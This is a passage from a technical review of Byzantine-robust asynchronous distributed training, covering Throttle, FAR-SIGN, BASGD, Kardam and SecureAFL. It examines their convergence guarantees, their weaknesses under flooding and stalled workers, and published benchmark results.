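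In the flooding tests, the clipping radius was 100 and the attackers sent vectors of length 10, so centred clipping almost certainly left those vectors unchanged. The protection must have come from the weights and from the clipping of repeats. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether aggregating first arrivals one at a time works.

### What Throttle's theorem guarantees

The convergence theorem covers non-convex losses. It assumes that all workers draw on the same data and that no honest gradient is longer than G. It measures progress in effective steps. Each round's first gradients together count as one step, and each repeat counts according to its weight. The round in the table above has 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ = 1.875 effective steps.

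As the number of effective steps grows, most of the bound on the average squared gradient shrinks to zero. What remains, leaving out constants, is

θ · (cδσ² + G²b²/(q − 1)²)

Here b is the number of Byzantine workers, and θ is the number of rounds divided by the number of effective steps, which is 0.53 in the example. The term cδσ² is the usual error of a synchronous aggregator without momentum. The other term comes from the Byzantine workers' repeats and would remain even if honest gradients had no noise. Momentum alone therefore cannot remove it, as Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge.

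For five Byzantine workers, G²b²/(q − 1)² is 2500G² at q = 1.1 and 0.25G² at q = 11. The true gradient is never longer than G, so a limit above G² on its squared length gives no information.

The factor θ helps somewhat, because it is small when a round contains many repeats. But the weights limit honest workers as well as attackers. All the repeats in a round add up to at most (n − 1)/(q − 1) effective steps, so θ cannot fall very low. The table shows the repeat term for five Byzantine workers out of 25, in multiples of G². The last column includes the constant of 34 from the detailed proof.

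| q | Most steps one worker's repeats can add | Repeat term without θ | With the lowest possible θ | With the lowest θ and the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 2,500 | 10.4 | 353 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 100 | 2.0 | 69 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| 31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The guarantee is therefore meaningful only when q − 1 is several times b. With five attackers among 25 workers, q must be at least about 21 in the most favourable case and 30 in the least favourable. At q = 21, all the repeats in a round together add the equivalent of at most 1.2 steps, so Throttle can make little more than twice the progress of a synchronous round.

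A tighter proof would lower the constant but would not remove the error. Suppose the loss is x²/2, and 20 honest workers of equal speed each report about once per round while five attackers flood the server with gradients of −1. The honest gradients pull the model towards 0 with a force of 0.8x per round, and the attackers' repeated gradients push it away with a force of 5/(q − 1). At q = 11, these forces balance at x = 0.625. At q = 1.5, the push is 10, but the honest pull can never exceed 0.8 if G is 1, so the model drifts away for as long as the attack lasts.

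Flooding is less dangerous when honest workers differ in speed. While the slowest one finishes, the others send repeats, and in a long round nearly all of them approach the same weight limit as the attackers. Because honest workers are the majority, they then hold most of the total weight. This may explain why Throttle withstood flooding in tests at values of q for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The fastest of the 15 honest workers reported 15 times as often as the slowest, so a round would have lasted about 150 honest updates, or an average of ten per worker. At q = 1.1, the honest repeats would then count for roughly 75 steps and those of the five attackers for at most 50. Attackers who sent 94% of the updates would have had about 40% of the weight, and at q = 1.5 only about a quarter. Flooding would be a harder test if the honest workers were equally fast.

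### A worker that never reports

A round ends only when every worker has reported, so one silent worker keeps it open for ever. The others keep reporting, but the weights of their reports shrink towards zero. With 25 workers and q = 1.1, the model can move by at most 241 more effective steps before it almost stops. At q = 1.5 it stops sooner, because a worker's twentieth repeat has a weight of only 0.0003.

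A crashed machine does as much damage here as an attacker. Otsuka and colleagues mention faulty devices among the reasons for asynchronous training, but neither the algorithm nor the appendix includes a timeout or any other rule for a missing worker. The theorem remains formally true because it counts effective steps, which stop accumulating when a worker goes missing. An attacker who wants to avoid attention could report once an hour instead of going silent, which would limit training to 241 effective steps an hour.

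One of their experiments, without attackers, did include a slow worker. This worker, one of 40, slept for 100 times its computing time after each gradient, yet it still supplied 1.7% of the gradients, compared with an equal share of 2.5%. Other delays evidently took up most of each worker's time, so the experiment does not show how Throttle performs when a worker really is 100 times slower.

The usual remedy in synchronous federated learning, as Cox and colleagues describe it, is a deadline after which the server moves on to the next round. In Throttle, a worker that needed longer than the deadline would never complete a gradient, because the hard restart discards unfinished ones. Shorter rounds would also favour flooding, because honest workers would have less time to send repeats while attackers could still reach their limit. Closing each round after n − f workers have reported, as ByzSGD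 does, would have the same drawbacks.

### FAR-SIGN: steps of a fixed size

FAR-SIGN grew out of a simpler problem, studied in *Online Learning with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Reiffers-Masson and Thoppe, 2023), in which a server estimates the average of a random vector by querying workers, some of them malicious. Each worker measures the vector along one known direction. The server keeps a running average of that worker's answers, checks whether its own estimate is higher or lower along the same direction, and moves the estimate a fixed distance toward that running average, so a false answer can reverse a step but not lengthen it.

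Paul, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates*, extended this idea to training in May 2026. In FAR-SIGN each worker has a fixed list of directions, which the server also knows. An honest worker reports the slope of the loss along one of them, meaning the inner product of the direction and its gradient. The server stores a running average y for every worker and direction. When worker and direction a produce a new report Y, the server does the following:

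1. It moves the model by a fixed amount α along a, against the sign of the stored average: x ← x − α · sign(y) · a.
2. It updates the average: y ← y + β · (Y − y).
3. It sends the new model to the worker.

Suppose the model has one parameter, x, with a current value of 1 and a loss of x²/2. An honest worker's average is about 1, so each of its reports lowers x by α. An attacker can raise x by α per report by keeping its average negative, but sending −1,000,000 instead of −1 doesn't make the step larger. If three of five workers are honest and all report equally often, x falls by α/5 per update on average. The attackers slow training to a fifth of its normal speed but can't reverse it.

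The server takes the sign of an average because the sign of a single report can be wrong most of the time. Suppose an honest worker reports −1 nine times out of ten and 11 the remaining time. The reports average to the true slope, 0.2, but 90% of them are negative. Paul and colleagues note that plain sign-based SGD can fail this way even without attackers.

An average of old reports is useful only if the model has not moved far since they were made. For this reason α, the step size that moves the model, shrinks faster during training than β, the step size that updates the averages. For the main rate, α falls roughly like n^(−3/4) and β like n^(−1/2), where n now counts updates. These powers are 0.001 and 0.01 after 10,000 updates, and 0.000001 and 0.0001 after 100 million. The model therefore moves more and more slowly relative to the averages, which have time to approach the slopes at the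 current model. Each average also covers more reports as β shrinks, so its noise falls.

### When honest directions outweigh the others

FAR-SIGN replaces the usual requirement of an honest majority with a condition on the workers' directions. For any non-zero vector x, the absolute values of its inner products with the honest workers' directions must add up to more than those with the Byzantine workers' directions. Since it isn't known which workers are Byzantine, this has to hold for every group of workers as large as the Byzantine group.

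If every worker covers every parameter separately, all workers have the same total, and the condition requires only an honest majority. Ganesh and colleagues show that their version of the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. In their simulation with five workers, the estimate converged with two attackers and diverged with three.

Workers can also cover different directions. Paul and colleagues give an example with two parameters and four workers, one of them Byzantine. Each worker measures along only one direction: (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) or (−2, 1). For x = (1, 0), the absolute values of their measurements are 2, 0, 1 and 2. Whichever worker is Byzantine, the other three values add up to more than that worker's value, and the same is true of every other nonzero x.

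The choice of directions determines how much memory the server needs. When every worker covers every parameter, the server stores one average per worker and parameter. For 50 workers and a billion parameters, this takes 200 gigabytes at four bytes per average, a third of what SecureAFL's stored vectors would take. Using fewer directions saves memory, but with b Byzantine workers, the directions of any N − 2b of the N workers must still be enough to determine the whole gradient. Otherwise some vector x would have a component only along the directions of the other 2b workers, and if b of those were Byzantine, they could match or outweigh the honest b. For 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the server must store at least 1.9 averages per parameter, compared with 51 when every worker covers every parameter.

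### The convergence result

Under these conditions, FAR-SIGN converges with probability 1 to the set of points where the gradient is zero, for smooth losses that need not be convex. This result meets the standard that Damaskinos and colleagues set for Byzantine resilience, which Throttle's theorem does not. Like Throttle's theorem, the FAR-SIGN result requires all workers to have the same data.

After n updates, the limit on the average gradient is proportional to

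m^(3/2) · N · n^(−1/4 + ε)

where m is the number of directions per worker and ε can be as small as the user likes. This measures the gradient's size, not its square, so it corresponds to the familiar 1/√n for the squared gradient. It nearly matches the best possible rate for methods of this type without attackers.

But the factors in front of the rate are very large for a neural network. In the network that Paul and colleagues tested, each of 51 workers covered all 79,510 parameters, so m^(3/2) · N is about 1.1 billion. The theorem also counts a report along one direction as a whole update, and there were about four million combinations of worker and direction. According to the bound, doubling the number of workers would require 16 times as many updates for the same guarantee. The theorem shows that training eventually succeeds, but not that it does so in a practical amount of time.

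FAR-SIGN has a version for workers that can't compute gradients. Such a worker evaluates the loss slightly to either side of the current model and divides the difference by the distance between the two points. The convergence rate is then only n^(−1/6 + ε), or n^(−1/2 + ε) if noise adds exactly the same amount to both values, so that subtraction removes it. Using one batch of data for both evaluations doesn't meet this condition, because the slope of the loss on a small batch differs from the slope on all the data.

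### How flooding breaks FAR-SIGN's assumptions

The analysis assumes that every combination of worker and direction is equally likely to produce the next report. Ordinary differences in speed between workers violate this assumption. A worker as fast as A in the three-worker example could control the direction of training on its own.

Flooding makes the problem worse, because a fixed step size makes the size of a false gradient irrelevant but doesn't limit how many an attacker can send. If attackers send 60% of all reports, 60 of every 100 updates move the model the wrong way. In plain asynchronous SGD on the loss x²/2, honest gradients grow as the model moves away from the minimum, until they balance the attack. Under FAR-SIGN, an honest worker's step stays the same size however steep the slope, so the model keeps drifting away.

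Flooding also conflicts with the assumption that, within any one training run, a single bound holds for all workers' delays, though the server need not know it. An attacker with no limit on its speed can push delays past any bound. Without these restrictions on arrivals and delays, the impossibility theorem would apply to FAR-SIGN as well.

Paul and colleagues state that inverse-probability weighting can handle unequal arrivals. The server would divide each worker's step by the probability that a report comes from that worker. In the three-worker example, A's steps would be 0.54 times the normal length, B's 1.35 times and C's 2.43 times, which would give the workers equal influence over time.

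They do not explain how the server would learn the probabilities when an attacker can change its own. Suppose the server estimates them from past counts, and one of 20 workers has sent only 100 of the first 100,000 reports. The server then makes that worker's steps 50 times the normal length. If the worker now sends 100 reports in a row, the estimate adapts too slowly, and the burst moves the model about as far as 3,500 normal steps. A cap on the total influence of recent reports, like Throttle's, would limit such a burst, but it would change the algorithm that the proof covers.

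Ganesh and colleagues' original method avoids flooding because the server queries one worker at random and ignores the others. But if that worker had to compute a new gradient before replying, the server would have to wait for it or move on without it. Moving on would again give fast workers more influence.

### FAR-SIGN on MNIST

Paul and colleagues tested the gradient-free version on MNIST, using a small two-layer network and 51 workers. Twelve workers (24%) were Byzantine in the attack tests. For each update, one randomly chosen worker estimated slopes for 64 of the 79,510 parameters. Each comparison method combined CYBER-0, an existing Byzantine-resilient method that also relies on loss values, with 25 buffers and one of six robust aggregators.

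The table gives the time each method took to reach 80% accuracy and its highest accuracy, averaged over five runs. It shows only the best result among the six comparison methods.

| Attack | FAR-SIGN, time | Fastest comparison, time | FAR-SIGN, accuracy | Best comparison, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 s | 223 s | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| A Little Is Enough | 19 s | 266 s | 86.2% | 86.6% |
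| Random noise | 15 s | 205 s | 88.6% | 87.5% |
| Constant vector | 24 s | 249 s | 89.0% | 87.2% |
| Sign flipping | 37 s | 233 s | 86.9% | 86.0% |

FAR-SIGN reached 80% accuracy in 11 to 37 seconds. The paper's introduction gives 223 to 420 seconds for the fastest comparison method, but its detailed results, which the table uses, give 205 to 266 seconds. FAR-SIGN was therefore 6 to 20 times as fast.

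Most of this advantage comes from doing less computation. FAR-SIGN changes 64 parameters at a time, while the other methods construct a full vector of 79,510 entries for each report, wait for the buffers to fill and then run an aggregator. For the same number of loss evaluations, all the successful methods reached similar accuracy. The gap might be much smaller for workers that can compute gradients, because a gradient computation produces all the entries at once, but Paul and colleagues did not test that version. Accuracy below 90% is also low for MNIST. Most of the gradient-based methods that Otsuka and colleagues tested reached about 99% on it without an attack.

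The experiment also left out the difficulties of asynchronous training. Every worker computed its estimate on the current model, so there were no delays, and workers were chosen at random, so all were equally likely to report, as the theorem assumes. The results show that signs can withstand false values from a quarter of the workers, but provide no evidence about stale reports or flooding.

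## How do the methods compare when tested on the same attacks?

In September 2026, Otsuka and colleagues tested five asynchronous defences against the same twelve attacks. The defences were Kardam, BASGD, its momentum version BASGDm, Dahan and Levy's μ²-SGD, and Throttle. Throttle is their own method, so the comparison is not independent.

### Five defences on MNIST

The workers all used the same data to train a network with 66,230 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. Each run ended after 16,000 honest gradients, about four passes through the data. Five workers were Byzantine. There were probably 20 workers in total, not the 25 given in the paper's main text, because the appendix equates the 16,000 gradients with 800 rounds of 20.

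In the four standard attacks, Byzantine workers sent a third of all updates:

- an honest gradient plus random noise, which by the paper's formula is about 50 times as long as the gradient
- a reversed gradient, multiplied by ten
- "A Little Is Enough", with every entry a quarter of a standard deviation below the honest average
- "Fall of Empires", with the honest average multiplied by −6

The other eight attacks were the fixed-vector and random-vector floods, each run at four speeds. Depending on the speed, the attackers sent between 33% and 94% of all updates. The slowest floods hardly count as floods, because the attackers' share was the same as in the standard attacks.

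Otsuka and colleagues show most results as curves and give exact accuracies only for training without an attack and for "Fall of Empires".

| Method | No attack | "Fall of Empires" |
|---|---|---|
| Kardam | 70.3% | curve only |
| BASGD | 98.7% | curve only |
| BASGDm | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| μ²-SGD, weighted median | 99.2% | curve only |
| μ²-SGD, weighted geometric median | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Throttle, q = 1.1 | 99.2% | about 60% |
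| Throttle, q = 1.5 | 99.1% | about 60% |

In the reported tests, Throttle beat the other methods under almost every attack. It did better than BASGDm against fixed-vector floods, and better than μ²-SGD with the geometric median against floods and the "A Little Is Enough" attack.

The floods inevitably hurt μ²-SGD because it weights workers by how often they report. At three times their normal speed, the attackers already held most of the weight. BASGDm's losses are more surprising, because its buffers stop attackers from gaining extra votes by flooding. It had 11 buffers, and if the server assigned workers by number, each attacker was in a different one. When five buffers all push an entry in the same direction, the median of the 11 is whichever of the six honest values lies furthest in that direction, about 1.3 standard deviations from the honest average. With a fixed vector, this error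 has the same direction at every step, whereas the errors from random vectors would largely cancel.

The settings may also have hurt BASGDm. Otsuka and colleagues chose its step size by testing three values without an attack and keeping the most accurate. The largest, 1, was half a percentage point more accurate than 0.1, but it also makes every error ten times as large as 0.1 does.

They also tested BASGDm only with the trimmed mean. Paul and colleagues combined buffers with six aggregators. When Byzantine workers sent a constant vector, accuracy ranged from 8% with the trimmed mean to 87% with MultiKrum, and the median reached 84%. The median is a trimmed mean that drops the most values possible, so their trimmed mean probably dropped too few. A poor result for one version of BASGDm is therefore weak evidence against buffering in general.

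Kardam's 70% without an attack is far below its results elsewhere, and it varied widely between runs. The frequency filter is the likely cause. With f = 5, any 11 successive accepted gradients must come from 11 different workers, but the fastest honest worker reported 15 times as often as the slowest, so the filter would have rejected much of what the fast workers sent.

### Why Throttle failed against "Fall of Empires"

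Throttle reached 59.6% and 61.5% with its two values of q, more than 30 points below BASGDm and μ²-SGD. Otsuka and colleagues note that both of those methods use momentum, and expect that adding momentum to Throttle and tuning its clipping radius would narrow the gap.

The radius probably matters more. For each worker's first gradient in a round it was 100, which is so wide that clipping would rarely change anything. If 15 honest workers send 1 and five attackers send −6, the average is

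(15 × 1 − 5 × 6) / 20 = −0.75

so the first gradients of each round together move the model backwards. Momentum alone would leave this average unchanged, because the error does not come from noise. With an anchor of 1 and a radius of 0.5, each −6 would become 0.5, and the average would be 0.875. A radius that small works only if honest gradients stay within it, and this is where momentum would help, by reducing their noise.

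Throttle clips repeat gradients more tightly, to length 1. While honest gradients are at least that long, an attacker's repeat counts for no more than an honest one of the same weight. But the attackers' vectors are six times as long as the honest average before clipping, so once that average falls below one-sixth, clipping no longer shortens them. The attack therefore gets stronger as training approaches a good model and honest gradients shrink.

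### What defence costs when nobody attacks

Without an attack, all the methods except Kardam were within half a point of one another on MNIST. A second test by Otsuka and colleagues separated them more clearly. Forty honest workers fitted a linear model with 400 parameters by least squares. They ran as separate processes on a 20-core machine, so the delays were real. Each method could use 32,000 gradients and had its own tuned step size. The table shows how far the final loss was above the lowest possible loss, on average.

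| Method | Excess loss, in millionths | Compared with plain asynchronous SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle, q = 1.5 | 2.6 | 1/54 |
| Throttle, q = 1.1 | 7.1 | 1/19 |
| Plain asynchronous SGD | 137 | 1 |
| Synchronous SGD | 3,460 | 25 times |
| BASGDm | 6,990 | 51 times |
| BASGD | 8,890 | 65 times |
| μ²-SGD | 18,200 | 133 times |

BASGD, BASGDm and μ²-SGD all did worse than synchronous SGD. Their robust aggregators did not cause this, because the experimenters replaced them with averaging for this test. BASGD did worse partly because it takes few steps. With ten buffers and gradients arriving in random order, its server takes about 1,100 steps in the time plain asynchronous SGD takes 32,000. Using the robust aggregators would worsen the results further. In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) found almost no earlier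 theoretical work on the effect of robust aggregators when every worker is honest.

Throttle, by contrast, beat plain asynchronous SGD. Its clipping was switched off, so the gain came from the weights and restarts. Otsuka and colleagues say the weights allow a larger step size. But the weights also shrink during each round, which resembles the common practice of reducing the step size during training. The researchers tuned only a constant step size for plain asynchronous SGD, and a shrinking one might have closed some of the gap.

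It is also unclear which value of q is better. The paper's discussion favours 1.1, but the average result over three runs was better with 1.5. The results with q = 1.1 varied by as much as their average, so three runs are too few to decide.

When one worker slept after each gradient in the least-squares test, Throttle made almost the same progress per gradient, though it became less stable at q = 1.5. But a slow worker mainly delays training, and progress per gradient doesn't measure that delay. A synchronous server uses the same number of gradients whether it waits a second or a minute for the last worker, and Throttle also has to wait for the last worker before starting a new round.

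Some parts of a defence can pay for themselves, such as the clipping that Erickson and Johansson use against long delays.

### When workers hold different data

All the workers in Otsuka and colleagues' tests drew on the same data, but workers in federated learning usually have different data. *SpectralKrum* (2025) gives the examples of a phone whose data reflects its owner's habits and a hospital whose scans reflect its local patients. A worker that has seen only a few classes can send a correct gradient that points in a very different direction from the other workers' gradients.

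Suppose each worker's loss is (x − c)²/2, where c depends on its data. Four honest workers have c = 0 and a fifth has c = 10, so the best model for all the data is x = 2. At that point the gradients are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −8. Their average is 0, so a server that averaged them would stay at x = 2. Their median is 2, so a server that used the median would move to x = 0, which is the best model for the other four workers' data alone. An attacker that sent −8 would look the same to the server as the fifth worker.

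Delay makes this worse. Suppose the exact gradients of two honest workers at the same model can differ by up to ζ. The earlier bound on the expected squared difference between their gradients, computed at models x and y, then becomes

2σ² + (L‖x − y‖ + ζ)²

With σ = 0.1, L = 1 and steps of length 0.05, a delay of ten updates raises the bound from 0.02 to 0.27. A data difference of ζ = 0.5 alone has the same effect. Together they raise it to 1.02, almost twice the sum of the two separate bounds. A slow honest worker with unusual data can therefore look much more suspicious than one that is only slow or only has unusual data.

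Smaller steps, curvature corrections and momentum don't reduce ζ, because the workers' data still differ. Catalyst, the method of Cox and colleagues, avoids treating old updates as malicious, but an honest client with unusual data could still fall outside its largest group and be rejected. If no other client had examples of some class, the model would then lose its only training data for that class.

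Gao and colleagues ran the most extensive recent tests on such data and included their own method, SecureAFL. For CIFAR-10, they gave half of each class's images to a tenth of the 50 workers and spread the rest over the others. A fifth of the workers were malicious. The table gives error rates, except in the last column, which gives the range of success rates for five backdoor attacks.

| Method | No attack | Sign flipping | Random vectors | Adaptive attack | Backdoor success |
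|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous SGD | 22% | 48% | 80% | 86% | 88–100% |
| Kardam | 25% | 33% | 45% | 87% | 29–100% |
| BASGD | 29% | 42% | 81% | 89% | 43–100% |
| Sageflow | 28% | 58% | 83% | 81% | 92–100% |
| Zeno++ | 23% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 37–54% |
| AFLGuard | 25% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 17–32% |
| SecureAFL | 23% | 29% | 30% | 35% | 1–10% |

SecureAFL's clearest advantage was against backdoors. Zeno++ did almost as well against the other attacks, except the adaptive one, where it did slightly better, though results varied by up to three points between runs. Zeno++ and AFLGuard, which compare each gradient with one computed on trusted data, did better than Kardam and BASGD, which don't use trusted data. Sageflow also uses trusted data, but it did worse than undefended training against the sign-flipping and random-vector attacks. The comparison did not include BASGDm, μ²-SGD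 or Throttle.

Defences sometimes raised the error rate even when there was no attack. On Fashion-MNIST, AFLGuard had an error rate of 22%, compared with 12% for both plain asynchronous SGD and SecureAFL. AFLGuard probably rejected many honest gradients because they differed too much from the trusted one.

The ranking also changed with the task. On Udacity, a driving dataset divided among ten workers representing car companies, Zeno++'s error grew without limit under three of the four attacks. AFLGuard's error under sign flipping was 0.43, worse than the 0.29 of undefended training, while SecureAFL's stayed between 0.17 and 0.18. The adaptive attack on Tiny-ImageNet can't show which defence works, because it did no harm even to plain asynchronous SGD, whose error rate was 60% with the attack and 61% without it.

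Gao and colleagues also raised the longest delay on Fashion-MNIST from five updates to 50. Kardam and BASGD became much less accurate, and when attackers sent random vectors, Kardam's accuracy fell close to that of guessing. SecureAFL remained stable. But the simulation picked a worker at random for every update and drew its delay separately, so no worker was consistently slow. The tests therefore left out the hardest case, in which the same worker is always late and also has unusual data.

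The case for momentum as the remedy for "Fall of Empires" is also weaker when workers have different data. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) compared synchronous methods that keep momentum on the workers, as BASGDm does, with methods that keep it on the server. Differences in data hurt the methods with worker momentum most. In one pair of similar methods under sign flipping, the version with server momentum was about six percentage points more accurate. The tests had no delays, and the paper's own method keeps momentum on the server, but the results suggest that BASGDm's 96% may not hold for workers with different data.

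There isn't similar evidence for the two methods that cap each worker's influence, either. Throttle's tests used shared data, and FAR-SIGN's divided the data randomly, so the workers' data were nearly alike. Paul and colleagues leave data that differ between workers, and larger models, to future work.

### From small simulations to large models

In Otsuka and colleagues' comparison, the flooding attackers chose their vectors without using the honest gradients, and the attackers that did use those gradients sent only a third of the updates. A real attacker could combine the two approaches, for example by sending "Fall of Empires" vectors at 30 times the normal speed. It could also choose when to send its messages, whereas the simulated floods arrived at random times.

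The delays were also simple. On MNIST, Otsuka and colleagues' simulator generated the arrival times in advance, which made the comparison fair because every method faced the same sequence. The simulator assumed that messages took no time to travel, and it left out network failures and workers that leave during training.

The models were also small. The largest standard network in Gao and colleagues' tests, ResNet-20, has roughly 270,000 parameters. Some asynchronous tests have used text, including one by Cox and colleagues on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but they don't show how the defences would work on a modern language model. *Go With The Flow* (2025) described research on training large language models across independent machines, some of them Byzantine, as "non-existent".

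In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) have since trained language models with up to four billion parameters on as many as 176 untrusted workers. The largest model is about 60,000 times the size of the network in Otsuka and colleagues' comparison. But each worker holds only a few of the model's layers and passes its results to a worker with the next ones, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism, so no worker computes a gradient for the whole model. Trusted machines between the stages compare each result with a running average of earlier ones and flag workers whose results deviate too far.

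Unlike the asynchronous defences, Sentinel needs trusted machines throughout the pipeline, honest workers for the first and last layers, and a warm-up period with no attackers. It also treats a worker that sends old values as an attacker, but honest workers in asynchronous SGD routinely send gradients computed from old models.
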